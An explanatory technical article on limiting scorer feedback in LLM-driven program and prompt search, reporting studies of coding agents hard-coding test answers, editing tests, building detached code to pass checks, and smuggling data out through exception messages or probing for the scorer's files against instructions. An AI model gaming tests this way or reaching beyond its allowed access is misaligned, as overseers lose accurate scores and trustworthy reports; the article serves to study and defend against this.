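# Limiting the detail of scorer feedback in program and prompt search

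## What a scorer sends back to the generating model

In program search, a language model proposes many versions of a program, an automated procedure grades each one, and the grades guide the next proposals. Prompt search does the same with prompts, the written instructions given to a language model for a task. Engineers use both to look for mathematical constructions, faster GPU code, scheduling rules and better prompts for question answering.

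The *generating model* is the language model that proposes programs or prompts. Each proposal is a *candidate*, and the *scorer* is the automated procedure that runs a candidate on tests and computes its score. The *feedback detail* is how much of the scorer's output goes back to the generating model. Choosing it involves a trade-off, because a model that receives the failing inputs, the right answers and the error messages can repair a broken program quickly, but can also write a program that recognises those inputs and returns those answers.

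### The search loop

The search starts from one seed program and repeats a short cycle. Sakana AI's *Core Concepts* sets out the cycle for ShinkaEvolve, the company's open-source program-search system, and other systems differ mainly in the details:

1. The search software picks one or more earlier candidates, the parents, from an archive. It puts their code into a prompt along with the task description and the feedback on their evaluation.
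2. The generating model writes a new candidate, either as an edit to a parent or as a complete program.
3. The software checks that the candidate is well formed, for example that the model has left protected code alone.
4. The scorer runs the candidate and computes its score.
5. The software stores the code, the score and any text from the scorer.
6. The software updates the archive, from which it will draw the next parents.

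One of ShinkaEvolve's test problems is to write a program that places 26 circles in a unit square, without overlap, so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. In *ShinkaEvolve*, Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2025) ran 150 rounds on this problem and reported a better packing than the one from AlphaEvolve, Google's program-search system. A search's *evaluation budget* is the number of times it may call the scorer. AlphaEvolve's default budget is 100 candidates and its maximum is 100,000, according to Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference*.

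In prompt search, the candidate is a prompt. The scorer runs a language model with that prompt on a set of example questions and grades the answers. The rest of the loop is the same as in program search. OpenEvolve, an open-source system modeled on AlphaEvolve, can evolve both programs and prompts. Its developers report a 23% accuracy improvement from evolving prompts for HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark.

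### Where the scorer's output goes

The scorer's output goes to both the selection rule (the part of the search software that chooses parents) and the generating model.

A selection rule is a few lines of arithmetic. In one of ShinkaEvolve's rules, as Lange and colleagues define it, the software ranks the programs by score and picks the program of rank $r_i$ with probability

$$p_i = \frac{r_i^{-\alpha}}{\sum_j r_j^{-\alpha}}.$$

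With four programs and $\alpha = 1$ the probabilities are 0.48, 0.24, 0.16 and 0.12. Setting $\alpha = 0$ gives every program the same chance, and a very large $\alpha$ means that the best program is almost always the parent. A different rule in the same system uses the scores themselves. It gives each program the weight

$$w_i = \sigma\big(\lambda\,(F(P_i) - \alpha_0)\big)\cdot\frac{1}{1+N(P_i)},$$

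where $F(P_i)$ is the program's score, $\alpha_0$ the median score, $\sigma$ the logistic function, $\lambda$ a setting for how strongly scores count, and $N(P_i)$ the number of offspring the program already has. A program at the median has weight 0.5 while it has no offspring and 0.1 once it has four.

Neither rule involves the generating model, so both would work just as well if the prompt contained no scores. A designer can therefore cut down what the model receives and still choose parents on exact scores. In DSPy, a framework for building software out of language-model calls, a scorer can already return a number together with written feedback. According to DSPy's *Metrics and evaluation*, the evaluation tool uses only the number, while GEPA, one of DSPy's prompt optimisers, uses both.

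The archive can also hold more than either recipient gets. *AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) stores each candidate's printed output and full error traces but withholds them from the model, so that a candidate cannot use them to leak facts about the test data. The model receives the metrics after a successful run and the type and location of the error after a failed one. If the scorer itself rejected the program, the model also receives a diagnostic message.

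A prompt can still carry some ranking information when every score is removed. A parent usually appears in the prompt because it scored well, and the model can infer this. ShinkaEvolve puts top-scoring programs next to the parent, and OpenEvolve's published sample configuration adds three top performers and two programs chosen for diversity.

### Levels of feedback detail

The table lists the levels of feedback from least to most revealing, for a scorer with 20 pass-or-fail tests. A message that can take $k$ different values carries at most $\log_2 k$ bits of information.

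| What the generating model receives | Possible messages | Maximum information per evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0 bits |
| Better or worse than the best so far | 2 | 1 bit |
| All-or-nothing pass | 2 | 1 bit |
| Aggregate score (here the pass count, 0 to 20) | 21 | about 4.4 bits |
| Per-test results | 1,048,576 | 20 bits |
| Failing inputs | no fixed number | depends on the length of the inputs |
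| Expected against actual outputs | no fixed number | depends on the length of the outputs |
| Error text and logs | no fixed number | depends on the length of the text |

An *aggregate score* is one number for the whole test set, and *per-test results* show which tests the candidate passed. *Coarse feedback* is an aggregate score that the scorer rounds, compares with a threshold, or releases only when it improves.

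The bit counts are maximums, reached only when all of a message's possible values are equally likely. If one candidate in twenty passes every test, an all-or-nothing result carries about 0.29 bits on average. If each test is independent and equally likely to pass or fail, the pass count carries about 3.2 bits and the per-test results carry the full 20. The two one-bit levels also differ in practice. On a hard task, an all-or-nothing scorer can return "fail" hundreds of times in a row, whereas a comparison with the best candidate so far still shows small improvements.

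Extra decimals add information only if they distinguish scores that would otherwise round to the same value. Twenty equally weighted tests allow only 21 pass rates, all multiples of 0.05, so printing 0.8500 instead of 0.85 adds no information. A continuous score between 0 and 1, such as a rescaled running time, has 10,001 possible values at four decimals and can therefore convey up to 13.3 bits.

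Information also adds up over a search. Over 100 evaluations, a scorer can return at most 100 bits through all-or-nothing results, about 440 through pass counts and 2,000 through per-test results. If the 20 tests have yes-or-no answers, the complete answer key is 20 bits. When the scorer returns per-test results, a candidate that always answers "yes" exposes the whole key in one evaluation. Pass counts can expose the same key over more evaluations, through attacks that compare exact scores.

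For feedback more detailed than per-test results, the number of bits is not much of a guide to how much a message reveals. A thousand characters of plain text can carry about 6,600 bits, but a long log about a missing bracket may contain nothing about the tests, while the short line "expected 541, got 540" reveals an answer. The last three rows are therefore ordered only roughly, by what each kind of message can reveal, and particular messages will not fit the order. Some scorers send all three kinds together. *evaluation metrics*, a guide to writing scorers for GEPA, gives a sample record with the test input, the candidate's output, the expected answer, the error and a suggested fix.

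### What AlphaEvolve returns

Google Cloud offers AlphaEvolve as a service, and customers write and run their own scorers. According to Google Cloud's *Logical architecture of an evaluation harness for AlphaEvolve*, the scorer returns one overall score for AlphaEvolve to maximise, a breakdown into sub-scores and penalties, and text with logs and details of failures. The text goes into later prompts. In the programming interface, the message consists of numerical scores, ideally three to five at most, and a list of up to about ten short labelled texts, or "insights". Google Cloud's examples include insights that a candidate passed 5 out of 5 unit tests and that it ran 3% slower on a large dataset.

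The generating model receives the scores as well as the insights. Google Cloud's *Scoring approaches* advises customers to rescale very small scores because the model may not meaningfully distinguish 1e-7 from 1e-8 in its prompt. The API reference lists prompt settings for background documents, the amount of surrounding code and the choice of model, but none for hiding scores. A customer can easily send fewer insights. They can also round the score, but the selection rule then gets the rounded score too.

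Google recommends more detailed scores. Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns* says a candidate that passes 4 of 5 tests should get 0.8, because partial credit speeds up the search. *Scoring approaches* gives the main argument, which is that many candidates tie under a win-or-lose score, so AlphaEvolve cannot distinguish near misses from poor solutions when it picks parents. This is a good reason to give the selection rule a fine-grained score, but a much weaker reason to put that score in the prompt.

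For text, the argument does concern the model. Google Cloud's *Context and prompt configuration* recommends specific, concise messages so that the model can avoid repeating its bugs. All of this is engineering advice, which Google Cloud gives without measurements. Its pages also disagree about candidates that fail basic validation. One describes their logs as useful only for later analysis, whereas the *Logical architecture* page has failure details going into later prompts. Perhaps both hold in practice, because a candidate that fails validation gets a huge negative score and AlphaEvolve ignores it, so its log has little chance of reaching a prompt.

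### What ShinkaEvolve and OpenEvolve return

A ShinkaEvolve scorer returns a main score (`combined_score`), public metrics, private metrics and text feedback. Sakana AI's *Getting Started* says that public metrics appear in the web interface and the logs, and that private metrics are for internal analysis and debugging. It does not define "public" as visible to the generating model, though the name suggests that meaning. In the ShinkaEvolve paper, Lange and colleagues store the score, the public metrics and the text feedback as context for later proposals, and their prompt template includes performance metrics followed by text feedback. They do not list private metrics as something the model receives.

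Marking a number private hides it from the generating model only if no other field sends the model the same number. In Sakana AI's circle-packing example, the private field contains the sum of the radii, which the model also receives as the main score.

The starter code in Tessl's *shinka-setup*, a copy of Sakana AI's setup instructions for coding agents, has a more serious weakness because it takes both the score and the text feedback from values that the evolving part of the candidate returns. The code is a placeholder for the user to replace, but if a user kept it, a candidate could set its own score and put any text into the next prompt.

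In OpenEvolve, the scorer returns metrics and "artifacts", which are pieces of text or data about the run. The documentation gives error output, profiling data, compiler warnings and comments from a second language model as examples. The software copies artifacts into the next prompt under a heading for execution feedback. The sample configuration has separate switches for collecting artifacts and for including them in prompts, so a user can stop sending artifacts to the model without changing the scores used for selection. The developers recommend using artifacts and list ignoring them as a common pitfall.

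### Exploits, special-casing and overfitting by selection

An *exploit* is a candidate, or a way of producing one, that raises the score without doing the intended task better. Google Cloud warns of a simple case: if the score rewards short code by counting characters, the model deletes the comments. Badly weighted sub-scores invite exploits too. For a game-playing program Google Cloud suggests the score

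$$\text{matches won} + w \cdot \frac{\text{points scored}}{\text{points possible}}$$

with $w$ below 1, so that points only break ties. Suppose a careless designer sets $w = 10$. A program that wins six matches with half the possible points then scores 11, and one that wins four matches with three quarters of the points scores 11.5. The search will favour the program that loses more often.

*Special-casing* is an exploit in which a candidate recognises particular test inputs and returns the expected answers. For example, if the task is to compute the $n$-th prime number and the tests use $n$ = 10, 100 and 1,000, a program with three if-statements that return 29, 541 and 7,919 passes every test but works for no other $n$. A prompt can special-case too, by containing the answers to the test questions. The generating model needs some knowledge of the tests to write such a candidate, and feedback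 is one source of it. Tests are therefore commonly divided into *visible tests*, whose inputs and expected outputs the model may see, and *hidden tests*, which count towards the score but whose contents are kept out of the prompt.

Overfitting by selection can produce the same inflated score without any exploit. If 100 independent candidates would each pass 70% of all possible tests, and each is run on 20 tests, there is a 97% chance that at least one will pass 18 or more by luck. The search keeps that candidate and reports a pass rate of at least 90%, although the program is no better than the other 99.

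The *held-out gap* is a candidate's score on the tests used in the search minus its score on tests the search never used. In that example, it is about 20 points or more. Lange and colleagues risked such a gap when they evolved programs for ten competitive-programming contests using scores on public test cases, then submitted the best ones to private tests. In its announcement, *ShinkaEvolve*, Sakana AI reports an average improvement of 2.3% and "limited overfitting to the public test cases".

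A large held-out gap can come from special-casing or from bad luck in selection, and someone has to read the candidate's code to tell which. An exploit can also leave only a small gap, since a program stripped of its comments is just as short on new tests. Less detailed feedback makes special-casing harder because it gives the generating model less information about the tests, but it does little against overfitting by selection if the selection rule still picks the highest exact score on the same 20 tests.

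## Test inputs and expected outputs

Suppose the task is to write a function that counts the ways to pay an amount with coins of 1, 5, 10 and 25 cents. A candidate program ignores the 25-cent coin, and the scorer returns "input 25, expected 13, got 12". The generating model can infer that the program misses one way of paying 25 cents, a single quarter, and add the missing coin. It can also pass the test by adding a line that returns 13 whenever the input is 25.

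### How a lookup table grows

Suppose the scorer has 20 such tests and reveals the first two failures each round, each with its input and expected output. The search starts from a stub that returns 0 for every amount.

| Candidate | Tests passed | Failures revealed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 → 4, 25 → 13 |
| 2 | 2 | 50 → 49, 100 → 242 |
| 3 | 4 | tests 5 and 6 |
| … | … | … |
| 10 | 18 | tests 19 and 20 |
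| 11 | 20 | none |

The third candidate can be two lines long:

```python
def ways(n):
    return {10: 4, 25: 13, 50: 49, 100: 242}.get(n, 0)
```

After ten rounds of feedback the table has all 20 entries, and the eleventh candidate gets a perfect score. But it returns 0 for every other amount, and the model has never written code that counts coins. Each round adds two entries, because the table already passes the old tests and the scorer always moves on to two new ones. Each round also raises the pass rate by 0.10, so a selection rule that favours high scores keeps picking the newest table as the parent.

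The table can also supplement a program that partly works. If the program already passes $h$ of $T$ tests and the scorer reveals $r$ failures per round, adding the remaining branches takes $\lceil (T-h)/r \rceil$ rounds. With $r = 2$, a program that passes 14 of the 20 tests needs three rounds.

Any current model can write the coin function, so a table is unnecessary. Special-casing becomes a practical problem when the general function is so hard that adding a few more branches is easier than writing it.

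### Failing inputs in program synthesis and repair

Program searches used failing inputs as feedback long before language models wrote the programs. In counterexample-guided synthesis, which Armando Solar-Lezama and colleagues introduced in 2006, a synthesiser proposes a program that is correct on every input collected so far. A verifier then looks for an input on which the program violates a formal specification. If it finds one, that counterexample joins the collection and the synthesiser tries again. If it proves that none exists, the search ends. Each counterexample narrows the search by ruling out the current program and usually many others.

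A lookup table does badly in this loop. If the coin function has to work for every amount up to a million cents, a table with 20 entries fails as soon as the verifier tries an amount that isn't in it, and the verifier can keep supplying counterexamples until the table has a million entries. Many synthesisers also limit programs to a short template with no room for a table. By contrast, a scorer with 20 fixed tests can supply at most 20 counterexamples, and a language model can write enough branches to cover them all.

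Automated program repair, in which software searches for a patch that makes a program pass its tests, had this problem with fixed tests from early on. *Automatic Programming* (2024) describes any set of inputs and expected outputs as an incomplete specification of the program. In 2015 Smith and colleagues measured the consequences by judging patches on independently written tests that the repair tools had not used. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) summarises their results. Patches made with stronger repair tests tended to do better on the independent tests, at least for small programs, and minimising patches did not eliminate overfitting. Patches by novice human programmers also overfitted. *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025) credits Smith and colleagues with the term "overfitting patch".

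The repair tools of that period could overfit to tests without reading them. GenProg, one of the best known, ran the tests to find the statements most likely to be at fault, focused its random edits there, and graded the results by running the tests again. It did not use the expected outputs to write code, so it overfit by selecting bad patches that happened to pass. According to Wu and colleagues, Long and Rinard found that wrong patches that passed the tests outnumbered correct ones by orders of magnitude in the search spaces of two later tools. A language model can overfit in this way too, and it can also read a test and write the expected output into the code.

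### What coding agents do with visible tests

The best-documented lookup table comes from *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), which gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, from a JSON parser to an operating-system kernel. Coding agents are language models that edit files and run commands by themselves. The visible tests check one feature at a time, and the held-out tests combine the same features. An outer search program selects which version of the code the agent works on next.

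One task was to write a C compiler. OpenAI's Codex agent ran the visible test programs through GCC, an existing compiler, and stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table. Its "compiler" looked up the source code it received and emitted a program that printed the stored output. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search chose the table because it scored higher on the visible tests. Withholding the expected outputs would not have helped much, since the agent had the inputs and a compiler that could produce the outputs.

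Such deliberate exploits were rare in *SpecBench*. Most of the gap between visible and held-out scores came from programs whose features worked separately but not together. One SQL database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones, because its code for grouping rows could not find columns that came from a join. Zhao and colleagues also made more tests visible, including some that combine features. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the SQL task, but it grew by 25 points on the C compiler and barely changed on several other tasks. Showing a model more tests can therefore make its program more general, at least when the model can write the general program and lacked only the information the tests provide.

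Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, counted special-casing on smaller problems. They gave three agents, running on 2025 models, 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of competitive-programming tasks, and put most of the test cases in a file that the agents could read and edit. On the 145 problems whose tests agreed with the problem statement, Codex hard-coded answers once, Anthropic's Claude Code three times and Google's Gemini CLI never. On the other nine, either several outputs were valid and the tests accepted only one of them, or some tests broke the stated rules. Codex hard-coded answers on four of those nine, Claude Code on three and Gemini CLI on two. Nine problems are very few, but the difference is large, and it fits the idea that agents special-case mostly when an honest solution would fail the tests.

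There is no sharp line between special-casing and ordinary bad programming. Claude Code submitted what Gabor and colleagues call heuristic solutions on about a fifth of the 145 problems. A typical one solves small inputs properly but returns a fixed answer, such as 0, for all large ones, because 0 is usually right. Three of these solutions passed even the held-out tests. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a study of rewards for coding agents, lists branching on sample inputs, expected strings, file paths and the names of test data as forms of overfitting to visible tests. In one example, an agent fixing the date library Carbon added a condition derived from the setup of a visible test, which looks much more like normal code than a 2,900-line table does.

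### Tests that contradict the task

It is often hard to tell whether a passing program is an honest solution. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this problem by altering the tests of existing benchmarks so that the tests contradict the written task. A program that passes must then have violated the specification, so the pass rate on the altered tasks is a cheating rate, ideally 0%.

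The researchers altered the tests in two ways. A one-off change gives a single test a wrong expected value, for example 3 where the right answer is 2. A conflicting change adds a copy of a test with a different expected value, so the two tests contradict each other. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the changes for 103 LiveCodeBench problems and 349 tasks from SWE-bench, which asks for fixes to real bugs in open-source Python projects. For SWE-bench, the researchers ran the original fix and the unmodified program against the altered tests and threw out any alteration that either of them passed.

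A program can pass a one-off test with a single extra branch. Two conflicting tests expect different outputs for the same input, so a plain lookup table cannot pass both, and the models found other ways to do it. Claude Sonnet 3.7 counted the calls to a function and returned a different database name on the second call. GPT-5 wrote an object that compares as equal to any string.

In the main SWE-bench experiments, the agents could read and edit the tests and submit up to ten times, with feedback about failed tests. They were instructed to follow the specification, to stop and explain if a test was wrong, and not to modify the tests. GPT-5 nevertheless cheated on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones. In a simpler setup without tools, it cheated on only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench problems. On the one-off SWE-bench tasks, OpenAI's models mostly special-cased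 the tests, while the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited them.

Zhong and colleagues then compared three kinds of access to the SWE-bench tests:

- With full access, the agent could read and change the tests, as in the main experiments.
- With read-only access, the agent could still see every input and expected output, but the scorer undid any change to the tests. This stopped cheating by editing, which helped most with Claude Opus 4.1, and it kept performance on the original benchmark up. Special-casing and trick objects remained possible.
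- With hidden tests, cheating fell to nearly zero, but the agents also solved fewer of the original, unaltered tasks.

A few programs passed the impossible tests even though the agents writing them had no access to those tests. In a footnote, the researchers say most of these seem to come from agents that generalised their solutions to allow for unexpected tests. A program that handles extra cases to be safe can satisfy a wrong test by accident, so these passes are probably not all cheating.

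Repeated attempts had a smaller effect. Averaged over the models, allowing several submissions with feedback raised the pass rate on the original SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83% and the cheating rate on the conflicting ones from 33% to 38%. The researchers suggest that models may be more inclined to cheat after honest attempts fail.

These comparisons varied access to the tests and the number of attempts, but not the wording of the feedback. They therefore do not show whether a shorter failure message would have reduced cheating while the agent could still submit repeatedly. Changing the instructions had a large effect on cheating. On conflicting LiveCodeBench problems, a strict prompt cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1%. On conflicting SWE-bench tasks, letting the agent stop and ask for a human cut GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9%, but had little effect on Claude Opus 4.1's.

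The cheating rates probably overestimate cheating in an ordinary program search, where an honest pass is possible. They may be more accurate for a stalled search, where the generating model keeps receiving the same failures and cannot fix them. Cheating is also difficult to detect afterwards. When Claude models read the transcripts to look for it, they caught 86–89% of the cheating on LiveCodeBench but only 42–65% on SWE-bench.

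### Pass or fail without the test

A scorer can hide a test's contents but still report whether the candidate passed. *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2025) compared this with showing the test. The system studied writes a patch for a reported bug and, separately, a test based on the bug report. If the patch fails that test, a language model revises the patch or the test, for up to 15 rounds. The project's acceptance tests stay hidden and determine whether the patch counts as correct.

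In one setting, the model received the generated test and extra information, such as the line that probably contains the bug. In another, it received the extra information but only a pass-or-fail result for the test. In the third, it received only the pass-or-fail result. The table shows how many of the patches that eventually passed the generated test were still wrong.

| What the model received | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
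|---|---|---|
| Test and extra information | 14 of 22 (64%) | 13 of 22 (59%) |
| Pass or fail, and extra information | 13 of 18 (72%) | 12 of 17 (71%) |
| Pass or fail only | 8 of 14 (57%) | 11 of 16 (69%) |

Hiding the test produced fewer passing patches and no clear drop in the share of wrong ones. A change of one or two patches would reorder the rows, so the experiment cannot rule out a modest benefit. The generated tests were also imperfect, and a patch that satisfies a bad test without gaming it still counts as overfitting here. Much of the problem may therefore come from bad tests, which hiding does not fix. Even when Ahmed and colleagues revealed the real acceptance tests, 13 of the 223 patches by Claude that passed them broke something else in the project.

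Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026), in *Building to the Test*, looked at what agents build when they receive only the names of the tests and whether each one passed. The task was to rebuild a table component from Microsoft's Fluent UI, written for the React web framework, as a reusable library for a different framework, Angular. The scorer had 222 tests of visible behaviour, such as "sort arrow moves to clicked column". Since a library does nothing on its own screen, the tests ran on a demo application that was supposed to use the library. The experiment had three conditions:

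- In c0, the agent had no access to the tests and decided for itself when the work was finished.
- In c3, the agent could run the tests whenever it liked. The instructions described them as "a development aid, not as the goal".
- In c9, the agent could also run the tests, but the instructions no longer contained that warning and asked it to use the tests to verify its work.

In each condition, GitHub's Copilot agent did the task three times with Claude Opus 4.7 and three times with GPT-5.5. Besides the scores, the researchers checked four parts of each library: selection, sorting, column resizing and keyboard navigation. They counted a part as detached if the library lacked it, or if the demo contained its own copy and never called the library's version.

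| Condition | Tests passed, Claude | Tests passed, GPT | Detached parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| c0 | 177, 165, 189 | 148, 166, 173 | 0 of 24 |
| c3 | 222, 222, 222 | 221, 222, 161 | 6 of 24 |
| c9 | 222, 222, 222 | 222, 221, 221 | 14 of 24 |

Without the tests, the agents built real but incomplete libraries. When they had the tests, they reached nearly perfect scores, but in 7 of the 12 runs at least one of the four parts was detached. One GPT run scored 221 with a single file of 1,758 lines and no library. The GPT run that scored 161 in c3 never ran the tests and delivered a real library like those in c0.

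Ma and colleagues disabled the detached code to confirm that it did nothing. In one GPT run, all 29 resizing tests still passed after they switched off the library's resizing code. In a Claude run where the demo did use the library, the same change made 12 of the 29 fail. All 12 library parts that had a detached copy in the demo were unused in this sense.

This was an exploit, because the score rose while parts of the requested library were missing or unused. It was not special-casing, since the agents had no expected outputs to copy and the demos did sort and resize their tables. More held-out tests of the same kind would not reveal the exploit, because they would run on the same demo. Withholding the contents of the tests could not fix the problem either, because the scorer tested the demo rather than the library.

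The experiment is small, and the conditions differ in more than feedback. In c3 and c9 the agents also had a collection of examples from the React original. The c0 libraries came without demos, so the researchers wrote adapters by hand to score them. No condition returned only a pass count, and none returned inputs and expected outputs, so the results do not show how the detail of the feedback affects the problem. Ma and colleagues propose trying a pass count next.

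### Training answers in prompts

In prompt search, the generating model can write the answer key into the prompt in plain English. Suppose a training question asks when the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened, the system answers 1930, and the feedback gives 1932 as the reference answer. The model could add an instruction to distinguish the year a structure opened from the years of its construction, which might help with other questions. It could also add the sentence "The Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1932", which fixes that question and very few others. If the scorer uses the same 20 questions throughout and reveals the reference answers to two missed questions per round, the prompt can contain the whole key after ten rounds, as with the coin table.

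Some prompt optimisers deliberately include solved training examples as demonstrations, so a training answer in a prompt is not always an exploit. According to *GEPA* (2025), which introduces the optimiser of that name, such examples make up most of the text in prompts from MIPROv2, a competing method. GEPA's own prompts are less than a third as long and consist mostly of instructions. Solved examples do not inflate the score if the prompt is scored on different questions.

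GEPA can use separate sets of questions for feedback and selection. *Importance of Prompt Optimisation for Error Detection in Medical Notes* (2026) describes a setup in which the reflecting model, GEPA's generating model, receives scores and written feedback on training notes only. A prompt stays in the pool if it does best on at least one example in a separate validation set. A copied training answer doesn't raise the validation score unless the two sets overlap, but it can still survive if the same revision also contains a useful instruction. If a user gives GEPA the same questions for feedback and selection, every copied answer raises the score.

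There is little direct evidence of how often GEPA copies answers, and the concern rests mostly on how it works. The most specific discussion is in *P^2O* (2026), which combines GEPA with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems and argues that leaked answers cannot explain its results. Of the 1,980 hard problems in one run, fewer than 300 appeared in the feedback. The system filtered prompts using a separate set of 300 problems. It also assigned prompts without looking at the content of the question, so it could not match a stored answer to its problem. The trained model beat one trained by a standard method by 21.5 points on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, and by 11.0 points on the 2025 one.

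These four points are good reasons to think that copying did not produce the gains. They are weaker evidence that the prompts contain no copied answers, since all four could hold even if a prompt contained a handful. Searching the finished prompts for the reference answers would find verbatim copies, but it would miss paraphrased facts and return many accidental matches for short numerical answers.

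## Error messages and program output

The scorer computes the score, but the candidate can write much of the error text. A Python program can raise an exception with any text in its message, including an input it has just received, and it can print the same text. If the search software copies this text into the next prompt, a candidate running inside the scorer can send data about the hidden tests back to the generating model.

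Suppose the coin problem has 20 hidden amounts and the scorer runs all the tests in one process. A candidate could record each amount as it arrives, then raise an exception on the last test with the full list in the error message. The candidate would fail the evaluation, but the next prompt would contain every hidden input. Twenty amounts of up to three digits, with separators, fit in 79 characters.

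Error text can also accidentally reveal the scorer's code or test data. After a crash, Python prints a traceback, which lists the chain of function calls that led to the error, usually with a file path and a line of source code for each. These lines often include some of the scorer's code as well as the candidate's. Even a routine message can contain test data. For example, when a program looks up a missing dictionary key, Python prints the key.

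A model that can read the scorer's code can tailor a program to its tests. *Where Autonomy Belongs* (2026) prints a signal-processing program that a search produced with the scorer exposed. The program recognises the scorer's five fixed families of test signals and sends each to a separately tuned procedure. A comment in the code mentions tuning "against the grader's fixed seeds". The program scored 0.809 on the original tests and 0.688 on signals from a different distribution, whereas a program from a search with a protected scorer scored 0.719 and 0.730. The two programs come from different search methods and serve only as illustrations, so the numbers do not measure the effect of exposure. A traceback reveals only a few lines of the scorer, but its file paths show where the rest is.

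### How training data came back in exception messages

AgenticEvolve divides a search among three islands, groups of candidates that develop separately and occasionally exchange their best programs. A language-model agent runs each island and submits candidates to the scorer. In an early run, candidates used an accidentally disclosed path and their own exception messages.

The task was to recover an equation for the growth of a population $P$ over time:

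$$\dot{P} = P\,(a + bP + c\sin\omega t)$$

The frequency $\omega$, which is about 0.776, makes the problem difficult. The scorer automatically fits the constants to the training data, but from its usual starting point it converges to a wrong frequency. Candidates that had the right formula but left $\omega$ for the scorer to fit therefore had errors between 0.93 and 0.97, on a scale where always predicting the average gives 1.

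Peng and colleagues report a run from a comparison in which the agent could submit candidates but could not run its own experiments on the data. A candidate on one island crashed, and the traceback revealed the scorer's location on the computer. Later candidates on that island searched the task directory and loaded the training file. While the scorer was running them, they scanned frequencies and fitted constants, then returned the results in exception messages. The frequency they found spread to the other two islands when the islands exchanged programs. Candidates in six other runs guessed at paths or listed directories but did not find the file.

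The file held training data, not hidden tests, and the standard version of AgenticEvolve gives its agents the same data openly. But this configuration was supposed to show what an agent achieves without experiments, and the candidates were running experiments inside the scorer. If the candidates had been able to read hidden test answers, they could have returned them in the same way.

Peng and colleagues repeated all the runs in this configuration with two changes:

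- The feedback restriction replaced full tracebacks and printed output with AgenticEvolve's present short report, the type and location of the error.
- A load check rejects candidates before they run if they import anything except Python's math module and NumPy, a numerical library. It also rejects calls to functions that open files or execute code, and names with double underscores, which Python uses for its internals.

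The researchers then audited the new runs by searching the recorded code, feedback and model reasoning for suspicious patterns and reviewing every match by hand. In 14 of 3,988 evaluations, spread over six runs, the agent had tried to get values out of the scorer. Thirteen of these attempts used print statements or exceptions to return markers, statistics of the inputs or parameters. The other tried to load the training file from three guessed locations. None returned any data, and after each attempt the agent noted the missing output and went back to the search.

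### Which change worked

This question can't be answered from the study, because the same version introduced both changes and each method ran only once per problem. Peng and colleagues attribute the 14 failures to the withheld output, a data file missing from the evaluation directory, and the way the scorer calls candidates. The scorer passes candidates symbols instead of numbers, so a candidate on these problems never receives any data to send back. Of the three explanations, only the withheld output is part of the feedback restriction.

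Either change alone would leave a gap. With only the load check, a candidate could not read the file, but it could still report anything it had computed by raising an exception, which needs no forbidden module. On a task where candidates receive real test inputs, it could leak those inputs this way. With only the feedback restriction, a candidate could read the file, fit the frequency during the evaluation and use it immediately in its own equation. The model would then receive the improved score even though it saw no error text.

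The agent also found the frequency from scores alone. In the repeated run on the population equation, one island began at its 54th submission to write a trial frequency into the formula and adjust it according to the returned error. By the 107th submission it had reached 0.77605, close enough for the researchers to count the equation as exact. The scorer is supposed to support this kind of search, and the two changes left the information needed for it in place. They removed only a shortcut, without which finding the frequency took the agent more than fifty evaluations.

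### How often agents used the error text

Before the equation runs, Peng and colleagues ran 90 searches on two other problems, packing items into bins and scheduling jobs in a workshop, in which the models received full tracebacks. The scorer's path was exposed in 120 of the 131 failed evaluations, but no candidate or analysis script referred to it or read a file outside its own temporary directory. The models never mentioned the scorer's file or the files with the hidden instances in their recorded reasoning.

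An exposed path therefore often has no consequences. The difference may be that agents on the packing and scheduling problems could usually find some honest improvement, while the agent on the population equation was stuck. That would fit Zhong and colleagues' suggestion that models are more likely to cheat after honest attempts fail, but a single incident is weak evidence.

Two of the 90 searches used exceptions to return values. In one, an agent first tested whether it would receive an exception message. It then submitted a program that simulated about 150 packing rules on sequences it generated itself and returned the ranking in its exception message. In the other, a program returned its internal counters in an exception at the last call of the evaluation. Neither returned hidden data. However, the first agent was in the configuration without experiments, and it got the results of about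 150 trials through failed submissions that should have given it almost no information.

The agents that were allowed to experiment also received full tracebacks in the equation runs. On a physics equation, a traceback exposed the scorer's path. An analysis script then searched the home and temporary directories for the scorer's source code and tried to import it, although the agent's instructions told it to stay in its own directory. Both attempts failed, and the agent did not try again.

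LLM-SR, an older equation-search system in the same comparison, received no feedback on failures, and none of its 12,012 samples tried to read a file or output a value. This is only weak evidence for withholding error text, because LLM-SR also writes each candidate in a single request, with no continuing conversation where it could use a leaked file path.

All these counts depend on the records, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge that an audit cannot rule out effects that the records don't show. Their candidates ran as ordinary programs, without isolation by the operating system. Isolation is a separate safeguard that can block access to the files even when a message reveals their location.

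### Ways to filter error text

There are several ways to send less error text than OpenEvolve and Google Cloud recommend, but each also withholds information from a model that is debugging honestly.

**Fixed error codes.** The scorer can replace all error text with one of a few prepared messages, such as "syntax error", "exception" or "time limit exceeded". *Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026) measures leakage by adding up the maximum number of bits in each round's message. Eight codes allow at most 3 bits per evaluation, or 300 over 100 evaluations, while 200 characters of free text allow about 1,300 bits in a single evaluation.

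Error codes reduce the leak of hidden test data but don't stop it, because a candidate program can cause different errors depending on the data. For example, it could run past the time limit if the first hidden amount is above 50 and finish normally otherwise. Each such answer takes one evaluation, so extracting a large test set would take a long time. A model that isn't trying to extract the tests can see from a code what kind of failure occurred but not where, and the missing location matters more in a program of 500 lines than in one of 20.

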